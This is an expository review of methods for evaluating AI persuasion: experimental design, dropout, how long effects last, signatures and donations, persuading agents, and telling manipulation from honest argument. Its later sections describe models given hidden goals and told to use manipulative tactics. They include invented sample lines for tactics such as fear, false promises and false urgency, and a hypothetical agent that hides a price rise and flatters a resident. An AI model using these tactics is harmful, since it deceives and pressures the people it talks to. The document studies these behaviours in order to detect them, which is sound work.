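Stubborn and open residents are equally likely to get heads, so the bias in the table disappears. Comparing later ratings in the same way can show delayed effects. Each person also provides several coin tosses, so 32 people with four turns each would give 128. If rating changes at a single turn typically have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average effect would be about 1.8 points. Researchers would have to compare messages by the result of the coin toss, whether or not the agent used the message it was assigned, because an agent may find the assignment easier to follow with some people than with others.

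No persuasion study with human targets appears to have randomised tactics turn by turn, although using an AI persuader makes this easy. A human canvasser would struggle to follow a new instruction at every turn.

A related design gives every resident both tactics, one after the other, and randomises only the order. Here the effect of the first tactic can carry over into the second rating. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that averaging the two comparisons gives

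$$\tau + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the true average effect and $\delta$ is the difference in average carryover between the two orders. Carryover does no harm if it is the same in both. Researchers often test for a difference and use both ratings if they don't find one, but the test is weak. Liu and Zhang took a real experiment on 453 people with an effect of about 0.28 on a three-point scale, and altered the second answers in one of the orders by 0.20. This shifted the combined estimate by 0.10, over a third of its size, and the test still found nothing. They recommend arguing for equal carryover on substantive grounds, and reporting how much of a difference would overturn the conclusion.

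Evaluators can estimate a tactic's effect from past conversations in a way that works for a language model but not for a human persuader. If the model saw only the transcript and its instructions, nothing else about the person can have influenced its choice of tactic. Evaluators could restart the model from the same point a hundred times and count how often it appeals to authority. They could then take people for whom that share was about the same, and compare those who received the appeal with those who didn't. This doesn't work when the model nearly always or nearly never uses the tactic, because one group then has too few people to compare.

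### People who stop talking

Many studies let people decide how long to talk. Conversations in *The Hidden Puppet Master* ran from 5 to 10 turns, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) required at least three exchanges. In Moore and colleagues' personal group, people could stop after two messages or continue to ten. So the average rating at turn 8 comes only from people who chose to keep talking.

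Suppose 100 residents talk to an agent that persuades nobody. Half of them rate the traffic charge at 60 and half at 30, for an average of 45. If 30 of the opponents get annoyed and leave after the second turn, the average among those still talking rises to about 51. Measuring each person's change from their own starting point would remove this error, but the results would still be biased if the people who stay are easier to persuade. Dropout can also make the agent seem less persuasive than it is. If convinced people leave because they have nothing more to discuss, mostly holdouts will remain in the late turns, and long conversations will seem ineffective.

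Fixed-length conversations largely avoid this, because the same people give the ratings at every turn. They are somewhat less realistic, since a person who would have left after two turns may sit through the remaining turns without reading much. To find out whether longer conversations persuade more, researchers can randomly assign people to conversations of, say, two, four or eight turns and compare them by the length they were assigned.

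People can still quit a fixed-length conversation or be dropped from the analysis afterward. Moore and colleagues analyzed only completed rounds, and excluded people who averaged under 10 characters per message or under 5 seconds per reply. Rules like these remove participants who aren't trying, but the agent can affect who gets excluded. If an irritating agent provokes curt answers, excluding the people who gave them makes the agent look more persuasive than it is.

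The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, whatever they did next. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used this as its main analysis, with 1,523 people and 6,072 discussion topics. A secondary analysis left out the chats in which the participant stayed silent, which removed 53 people and about 6% of the topics. The main analysis estimates the effect of being offered a conversation. Because it includes silent chats, its estimate will usually be a little smaller than the effect on people who talk. The secondary analysis is meant to estimate the effect on people who talk, but it is unbiased only if comparable sets of people stay silent with the agent and in the control conversation.

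To keep everyone in the analysis, researchers need a final rating from each person, and people who close the browser don't give one. If 10% of the final ratings on a 100-point scale are missing, the group's true average could lie anywhere in a range 10 points wide, which is more than the effect of many persuaders. Asking people the final question as they leave helps. Collecting ratings at each turn also helps, because researchers can use the last one a person gave, assuming it wouldn't have changed much. But extra questions may drive people away. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the precision promised by repeated measurement assumes that it doesn't reduce the number of participants.

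## Whether influence is consistent, lasts and reaches action

Even a study that randomises its conversations, uses a large control group and gets a final rating from everyone shows only how far an agent moved certain people by the end of certain conversations. A charity that wants to use the agent, or a regulator that worries about it, will also want to know whether it would do as well on other subjects and with other people, whether the change is still there a month later, and whether anyone acts on it.

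Hackenburg and colleagues have evidence on all of this from four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets. In the first three, targets rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a partner, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to use facts in their arguments. The best human persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000, except in the group of random members of the public, where the top tenth got £10 each.

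| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It improved their results by 1.0 point, which could be chance. (The last lead in the table comes from the second experiment alone. Calculated within their own experiment, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching.)

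### Other issues, other people, other formats

AI beat the human persuaders on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also split the targets in 14 ways, by traits such as age and politics, which gave 49 overlapping groups. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them. The same people appear in every split, so these 45 results are not independent. In the other four groups, the lead may have missed significance only because the groups were small.

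The size of AI's lead varied with how much people agreed at the start. It was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those whose agreement was fairly high (the 75th). This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move, but a campaign that talks mostly to its own supporters should still expect a much smaller advantage from AI than the average.

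An average can also hide a few people who are more persuasive than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, which gave 318 estimates because the coached debaters had two each. Three were significantly above the AI's average at the 5% level. If every human had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly above it by chance, so the three are not evidence that some humans were better.

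They don't show that no human equalled the AI. Each estimate comes from about 13 conversations on average, and a human who did equal the AI would pass this test only 5% of the time. If ten of the persuaders had been that good, the test would more likely than not have missed all ten. The better evidence that none equalled the AI is that the persuaders differed little from one another. After shrinkage towards the group average, the best human estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. Based on fitted bell curves, a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. That figure depends on the far tail of the curve, where the data are least informative.

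The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared in one condition, where the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 points (95% interval: −1.7 to +1.6). The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

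The condition changed length and speed together, so it can't show the effect of either one alone. A result from long written chats may not carry over to short text messages, even if it holds for every issue and every kind of person.

Influence that is consistent across groups can still vary between individuals. The AI won on every issue, but about half of the targets who began by opposing the proposal stayed unconvinced after talking to it. The other 48% ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

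### The share that remains

Retention, the share of an effect that remains later, is a simple ratio. If $E_0$ is the effect compared with a control group right after the conversation, and $E_t$ is the effect at a later time $t$, then

$$R_t = \frac{E_t}{E_0}$$

Dividing by a small number makes the result unstable. If the two measured effects have standard errors $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_t$, and their errors are independent, the standard error of retention is roughly

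$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + R_t^2\,\sigma_0^2}}{E_0}$$

Suppose the estimates of the initial and later effects each have a standard error of 0.75 points, and half of the effect truly lasts. For an agent that initially moves people 13 points, the standard error of the percentage retained is about 6 percentage points. For an agent that moves them 2 points, it is about 42 percentage points, so a study could easily find that the effect vanished or that it hardly faded. If the initial effect might be zero, the percentage can't be meaningfully interpreted. Readers therefore need to see both effects and their intervals as well as the percentage.

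Luck in the first measurement also distorts estimates of retention. If twenty persuaders each truly move people 8 points, the best of them may appear to move people 13.6 points by luck. If half of the true effect lasts, a later measurement would find 4 points on average, so that persuader would seem to retain 29% of the effect instead of 50%.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their targets back, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions rated the same proposals again. They did this 5 to 10 months after the conversation, typically 10. The table uses only conversations with ratings at both times.

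| | Effect right after | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Most of the influence was gone. The AI's remaining effect was still distinguishable from zero, but its lead over humans had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4).

Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. That is true of the two percentages, but they are imprecise. Even if we treat the immediate effects as exact, the intervals in the table are consistent with AI retaining 3% to 26% of its effect and humans retaining −15% to 26%. The data show that AI's effect was larger at both times, but not that it faded more slowly.

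An old worry about persuasion experiments is that participants only tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such politeness wouldn't last for months, which is a good reason to believe in the 1.9 points found at the follow-up. It is much weaker evidence about the other 11 points, which may have reflected real opinions that people later forgot, or may have included some politeness.

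The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, so they could have chosen the analysis after seeing the results. But they reused the preregistered statistical model from the original experiments, which left them less freedom to do so.

### Two weeks, one month, two months

Earlier follow-ups, done after less time, found that more of the effect remained. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured UK adults' policy opinions again one month after conversations with GPT-4o in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. About a month later, 36% of the effect of a first conversation and 42% of the effect of a second remained. The first conversations covered ten issues and the second a much wider range, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few unusual topics.

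Two smaller studies measured moral views after two weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from fixed moral rules or from what would produce the most overall well-being. Participants answered the dilemmas a week before the conversations, during them and two weeks afterwards, and the researchers scored their rule-based and outcome-based thinking separately.

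Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the first score and 0.98 on the second. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, or 59% and 74% of their original size. Lyu and colleagues suggest that outcome-based thinking may last better, because its decline wasn't statistically significant and the decline in rule-based thinking was. But they would need to test the difference between the two declines directly, and with about 60 people per group, only a large difference would show up. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the figures show how far apart the two groups were, but not how far either chatbot moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

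The other study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports that the effect grew over two weeks, but there is little evidence of growth because average ratings didn't differ significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up. In the study, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, then discussed four of the acts with a persuasive chatbot and four with a neutral one. On the researchers' index of persuasion, the gap between the two conditions was 0.107 right afterwards and 0.128 two weeks later, a retention of about 120%.

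Regression to the mean may also have made the effect look durable. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. The average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 in the leniency condition and rose from 3.19 to 4.44 in the strictness condition. The overall average was about 6. If a fifth of the variation in first ratings was random error, the leniency average would have fallen by about 0.3 points and the strictness average would have risen by about 0.6 without any persuasion.

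The neutral condition can't correct for regression to the mean, because its ratings started near the middle and wouldn't be expected to move either way. Unlike persuasion, regression to the mean doesn't fade, so whatever it falsely adds to the measured effect has a retention of 100%. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled it out, but choosing the direction of persuasion by coin toss would have been more convincing.

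| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | 2 weeks | 59% and 74% of the gap between chatbots |
| Teng and colleagues | Immoral acts | 2 weeks | about 120%, doubtful |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK policy | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) followed up after two months and concluded that the reduction had lasted.

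The two policy studies are the most comparable in the table, because they share a country, a recruitment platform and several researchers, and they measured opinions in much the same way. Their results don't fit a constant monthly rate of loss. At a constant rate, the 39% of the effect that remained after one month would fall to less than 0.01% after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%, and even the low end of their range, 3%, is far higher than that. So either most of the loss comes early and the rest of the effect is fairly stable, or the newer models' arguments lasted better than GPT-4o's.

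The moral studies are harder to place on the curve. Moral views may last longer than opinions on policy, which the news gives people new reasons to revise. But the follow-ups in these studies also came sooner, after only two weeks, and repeated the same items, so some participants may have remembered their last answers. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, each person exchanged about 49 messages with the chatbot, far more than in a typical political chat. Subject, timing and design all vary together across the studies, so the table can't show which of them matters.

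Researchers could separate them by randomly assigning each person a topic and a follow-up date, say after two weeks, two months or ten months. Each person should come back only once, since extra questioning might help people remember what they said.

### Who comes back

When people drop out before a follow-up, a lasting effect can seem to fade. Suppose an agent moves 50 receptive people by 20 points each and has no effect on 50 resistant people, for an average of 10 points, and nobody changes their mind afterwards. If all the resistant people return but only half of the receptive ones do, the average at follow-up is 6.7 points, and a third of the effect seems to have faded.

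Both policy studies avoided this by recalculating the immediate effect using only the people who returned. In the example, that gives 6.7 points at both times and a retention of 100%, which is correct for these people. It doesn't show what happened to the others. People who had gone back to their old opinion may have found the survey dull and stayed away.

About 69% of the 4,055 people from the opinion experiments returned for the 2026 follow-up, at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human. The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have returned from each group. Teng and colleagues kept a higher share of their participants, 47 of 53, though losing six people could affect the results in a sample that small.

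When the rates do differ, researchers can calculate lower and upper bounds on the effect. If 80% of the AI group returns but only 70% of the control group does, an eighth of the returning AI group has no counterpart in the control group. Removing the eighth with the highest ratings gives the lower bound, and removing the eighth with the lowest ratings gives the upper bound. This method assumes that talking to the AI never put anyone off returning. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI's lead over humans remained after this kind of check and after reweighting, which counts people more heavily if they resemble those who dropped out.

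### From opinions to signatures and donations

An effect that fades in a month can still matter if the person acts the same day. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 people each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for this charity in earlier years.

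Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is as uncertain as retention, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. If AI's lead was 14.7 points, the true multiple might be little more than 2 or as high as 11. The 14.7-point lead is much more certain (95% interval: 11.3 to 18.1).

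About four and a half months later, returning participants received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new decision. The difference between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to +5.0), so at most about a third of the AI's original lead remained. The first donations still matter to a charity, which keeps the money even if the effect fades.

Opinions are much easier to measure than actions, so researchers would like to use opinions as a stand-in for actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* is the best evidence that they can't assume this works. Its two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, used real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate page, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. Conversations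 with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions. The combinations that changed support for the petition most were no better at getting signatures (r = 0.05). Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation between change in support and signatures was 0.18. Both correlations are rough because there are so few points. By the usual approximation, the first is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with values from about −0.6 to 0.8.

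Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue changed opinions the most of the eight strategies but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also had larger effects on opinions (r = 0.87 in the first experiment) but not on signing (r = −0.15).

The correlations compare strategies with each other, so they don't show that belief and action are unrelated within a person. A strategy can do well on one measure but not the other because the two measures can reflect changes in different people. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A supporter who already rates the petition 7 out of 7 can't rate it any higher, but she may not have signed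 it yet. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. An evaluator who measures only opinions will miss mobilisation.

Correlating each person's opinion change with whether they signed wouldn't settle the question either, because an obliging participant may move the slider and sign the form for the same reason, without one causing the other.

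The effect also depends on what the agent asks for. In the first petition experiment, the AI had instructions to get a signature, and donations to the organisation behind the petition rose by only 4.9 points of the bonus. In the Save the Children experiment, the AI asked for money, and donations rose more than four times as much. The charities, bonuses and models also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a test of one action is probably a poor guide to another. All these actions also required little of the participants, who were being paid to take part. A vote or a vaccination may be harder to influence.

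### When the persuaded party is an agent

Agents can also be the targets of persuasion, and researchers can record everything they do afterward. *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether persuading an agent about one subject changes how it works on another. In the paper's motivating example, an agent accepts an argument about online privacy and then consults fewer sources for a report on diabetes. The finished report looks fine, so the change would be visible only in the log.

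The researchers first asked an agent for its view on a controversial claim, such as whether universities should keep lifelong tenure for professors. The agent then read a sentence arguing for the opposite view, said whether it agreed, restated the view in its own words and named a consideration it would apply in future. After that, it wrote a program or researched a topic on the web. The models were small (GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B).

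Agents that had changed their view behaved much like agents that hadn't. None of the differences in coding or web research was statistically significant for any of the three models. Jeong and colleagues point out that the differences varied a lot between the six personalities they gave the agents, and suggest that opposite effects cancelled out. That is possible, but small groups of runs also vary a lot by chance. Repeating the experiment could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the difference for each personality goes in the same direction again.

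It is also doubtful how much the arguments persuaded the agents, because many would have changed their answer anyway. In a separate test of whether changes of view lasted, Llama changed its view and kept the new one in 87% of cases without a persuasive argument and in 66% to 81% of cases with one. For GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 52% without an argument and 63% to 69% with one.

The results were different when the researchers skipped the persuasion and told the agent, in the same message as the task, what it believed. Agents told that they believed the claim made 3.2 web searches on average, 27% fewer than the 4.3 made by agents told that they were neutral. They also visited 17% fewer pages, 4.4 instead of 5.3. The task required at least five different websites, so these agents fell short on average, which a simple count would have shown. Agents told that they disbelieved the claim behaved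 like the neutral ones.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that a belief affects behavior when it is part of the agent's starting context, and that merely expressed agreement does little. This is hard to accept because disbelief did not have the same effect. The claims came in opposite pairs, so an agent that disbelieves "tenure should remain as is" more or less believes that universities should change it. If beliefs changed the agents' behavior, disbelief should have changed it too. A likelier explanation may be that some feature of the affirmative wording made the agents search less.

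A later version of Jeong and colleagues' paper, retitled *Persuasion Propagation: Does Persuasion Change AI Agent Behavior?*, instead compares agents that read a persuasive message with agents that had a neutral exchange of similar length. Agents that read the persuasive message spent 56% longer on web research and covered 16.3% more websites, but they coded faster and made larger revisions. The web research result contrasts with the earlier finding that agents told what to believe searched less.

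The neutral exchange is an awkward baseline because it changed the agents' behavior. Agents that read the persuasive message covered about as many websites as agents that had no conversation, so the gap between the persuasive and neutral groups may exist because the neutral conversation narrowed the search. A chat about dogs is a reasonable stand-in for no persuasion when the subjects are people, but any text placed before an agent's task can affect how the agent does it. Evaluators therefore need to run both controls, one with a neutral conversation and one with no conversation.

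The later version also found broadly similar behavior whether or not the agent had accepted the argument, with some exceptions. When GPT-4.1-nano agents read arguments based on evidence, those who were persuaded made 5.3 searches and those who weren't made 3.3. But the agents weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, so the difference may have existed before they read anything. If having read the argument matters more than agreeing with it, asking an agent what it believes won't reveal whether an earlier conversation has affected its work.

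## Telling manipulation from other persuasion

Chloe's agent persuaded most people it talked to about the traffic charge, and most of the effect remained a month later. An agent could get those results by explaining the city's traffic figures accurately, or by falsely telling each resident that the charge would pay for repairs to their own street. Ratings measure how far, how consistently and for how long people's views moved, and these can be the same for honest and dishonest arguments. Ratings can also miss manipulation altogether, because an agent that tries but fails to terrify people into changing their minds has a persuasion delta of zero. Evaluators looking for manipulation need to define it and examine how the agent tried to persuade people.

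### Process, motive and harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation by its process. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It can bypass reasoning by working outside the person's awareness, or counter reasoning with a fear or desire the person wouldn't endorse on reflection.

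Under this definition, an attempt must be likely to convince people, but it doesn't have to succeed or cause any further harm. Rational persuasion can also end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. They admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame the client in the same conversation.

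*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is about systems that learn to manipulate without being designed to. It describes four features that a definition of manipulation could use, each with its own problems, but doesn't settle on one definition.

| Feature | What it means | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people would earn the system more reward in training | A system may ignore the incentive, or manipulate by chance without one |
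| Intent | The behavior makes sense as part of a plan to reach some objective | Hard to check without knowing how the model represents the world |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Asking people about it may prompt them to say yes |
| Harm | The person is worse off than if the system hadn't acted | Requires an estimate of how the person would have changed anyway |

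Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. It distinguishes systematic manipulation from accidental manipulation, and an evaluator needs many runs to tell which is occurring. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that this proxy sometimes backfires.

The European Union's AI Act adds a harm requirement. The Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

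The Act covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior. Although the word "purposefully" suggests that the Act requires intent, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even without an intention to manipulate.

### Three conversations about the traffic charge

The same conversation can count as manipulation under one definition and not under another. In the three invented conversations below, an agent tries to get Ana to sign a petition for the charge.

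In the failed scare, the agent tells Ana that a child on her street will die this year unless the charge goes ahead. She finds this ridiculous and doesn't change her rating.

In the wrong-figure case, the agent argues openly for the charge and says that a similar scheme cut traffic by 30%. The true figure is 12%, but the agent's training data contained the error. Ana finds the argument convincing and signs.

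In the flattering sequence, the agent has information that the charge will double after a year. It answers Ana's questions about buses and air quality accurately but never mentions the increase. It then tells her that she asks better questions than most people, and that someone so thoughtful will surely want to sign before Thursday's meeting, which she does.

| Conversation | Did Ana move? | Process definition | Article 5 |
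|---|---|---|---|
| Failed scare | No | Manipulative, if the message was likely to work on people | This conversation changed no decision |
| Wrong figure | Yes | Unclear | Probably not, because the error wasn't purposeful |
| Flattering sequence | Yes | Manipulative as a whole | Only if significant harm was likely |

The failed scare shows why evaluators shouldn't wait for a change in belief before calling a message manipulative. Even under Article 5, one failed attempt wouldn't exempt the agent, because the ban applies to AI systems, and the same message might frighten other people into harmful decisions.

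The wrong figure is harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information and doesn't state that this must be deliberate. Yet an honest mistake in an otherwise open argument seems different from a trick. Using Carroll and colleagues' features, an evaluator can say that the conversation misled Ana without intent to mislead. To check for intent, the evaluator can ask the same model, in a separate and neutral conversation, how much the scheme cut traffic. If it gives 30% again, it probably didn't invent the figure to persuade Ana, but if it gives 12%, the error looks more like a tactic.

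A judge that reads one message at a time would probably pass the flattering sequence, because the answers about buses are true, a compliment is harmless, and Thursday's meeting is real. The missing fact doesn't appear in any message, so the judge also needs to know what information the agent had. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that persuasion in a long interaction can happen in small steps that people sometimes don't notice.

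### Ten thousand people and Gemini 3 Pro

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test based on the process definition. The researchers, mainly at Google DeepMind, tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. They measured how often the model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how far people's beliefs and actions change compared with a control group (efficacy). They call the second measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because honest arguments may have caused some of the change.

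The test had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each country had separate studies on public policy, finance and health. The policy participants considered a national issue, such as police use of facial recognition. The finance participants divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a stable fund and a risky one. The health participants chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer or better-known side effects.

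The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. In the explicit condition, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the hidden-goal condition, it had a goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Participants in both conditions talked to the model for at least five turns. The control group instead read cards that mostly favored one side, so the comparison measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

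Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after. If they started on the opposite side from the model or the cards, the outcome was whether they crossed the midpoint. If they started on the same side or exactly at 50, it was whether they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 60 has to reach 80, but someone who starts at 98 only has to reach 99. These cut-offs discard a lot of detail, and small errors can move people across them, but the same rules apply to the control group.

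The researchers also measured two actions in each domain. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to consult a financial or health adviser. The other involved money. Participants could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest an extra bonus in the strategy they had chosen, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

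### Eight tactics and an uncertain judge

An LLM judge checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics. The examples here are invented.

| Tactic | What an agent might write about the traffic charge |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | "Without it, a child on your street will die this year." |
| Appeal to guilt | "Every time you drive into town, you harm somebody's lungs." |
| Othering and maligning | "The only people against it are selfish commuters." |
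| Doubt in one's environment | "You can't believe anything the local paper prints." |
| Doubt in one's perception | "You must be misremembering how long that drive took." |
| False promise | "Support the charge and your rent will fall." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone else on your street has come round." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "Decide tonight, or the chance is gone for good." |

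The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples labelled by outside experts. Of the replies it flagged, 92.8% contained the tactic, and it flagged 93.8% of all the replies that contained it. On a harder set, its accuracy was 57.3% measured against non-experts' labels. Akbulut and colleagues built this set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it contained many borderline cases and no obvious negatives.

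They also compared experts' labels with the judge's on a small sample of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the non-experts. Both figures are low, so borderline replies may have no settled answer.

False alarms on ordinary replies were probably rare. In simulated conversations where the model had no side to argue, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies.

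### More tactics, similar results

In the policy conversations, at least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the hidden-goal condition. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning. The outcome percentages in the table come from the study's published counts.

| Public policy | Explicit instruction | Hidden goal only | Cards |
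|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Others whose belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The model used tactics more than three times as often under explicit instruction, but none of the outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. The data don't rule out a moderate benefit from manipulation. The gap in people changing sides was about 3.5 points, but given sampling error, the true gap could be from about −3 to +10. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites a similar result from Sabour and colleagues in 2025, in which agents with only a hidden goal were nearly as effective as agents with explicit psychological strategies.

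Results in the other domains were more mixed. In finance, both AI conditions moved people much more than the cards, and explicit instruction strengthened belief in 49% of the people whose belief could strengthen, compared with 42% for the hidden goal. In health, 55% of opponents changed sides in the explicit condition, 41% in the hidden-goal condition and 46% with the cards. Akbulut and colleagues reported tactic frequencies only for policy, where they had validated the judge, so we can't tell whether the model used more tactics where explicit instruction helped more.

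The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Comparing AI with the cards could therefore make people seem more resistant to AI on health than on money, even if they aren't.

The two AI conditions differed in the number of tactics, and the hidden-goal model also had instructions not to deceive. A model told to frighten people may also give them fewer useful facts, and the two effects could cancel out.

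Akbulut and colleagues also looked for links between individual tactics and outcomes. When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs and actions in the model's direction. Maligning a group and casting doubt on the information around the person were both associated with more belief change. These results come from a revised analysis that corrected a data-filtering error in the first version. The researchers didn't adjust for testing many tactics and outcomes, so some of the links may be due to chance.

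The links also don't show that appeals to fear backfire, since the model may have turned to them when people resisted. The topic could also produce a link, if people are easier to persuade on issues where it is easy to blame a group.

In 22 of 24 comparisons, results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings about manipulation may not carry over across countries. That caution is sensible, but these tests combined the people who talked to the model with the people who read cards. They show that people in India changed their views or acted at different rates overall, which could reflect how they use rating scales or respond to any one-sided material. Testing whether the model's advantage over the cards differs by country would answer the question more directly.

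### What a count of tactics leaves out

The share of replies that contain a tactic can understate the share of people who encounter one. If a conversation has five replies and tactics appear independently, a rate of 8.8% per reply means that about 37% of conversations contain at least one tactic. At 30.3%, about 84% do. If tactics cluster in certain conversations, these shares are lower. Evaluators should report both the share of replies that contain a tactic and the share of people who encounter one, because one frightening lie may be enough to matter.

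A count also gives every instance the same weight. Suppose an agent falsely tells Ana in its first reply that the charge will save her son's life, then spends nine calm replies discussing how to pay it. Its rate is 10%. Another agent that makes three mild appeals to guilt in ten replies has a rate of 30%. The first agent has the lower rate, even though its whole conversation may depend on that false claim.

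The flattering sequence would score zero because the eight tactics include neither flattery nor leaving something out. A longer list would help with flattery. *The Hidden Puppet Master* uses 17 tactics, including flattery and the "foot in the door", which means getting a small commitment first. But the order of the messages would still not affect the score.

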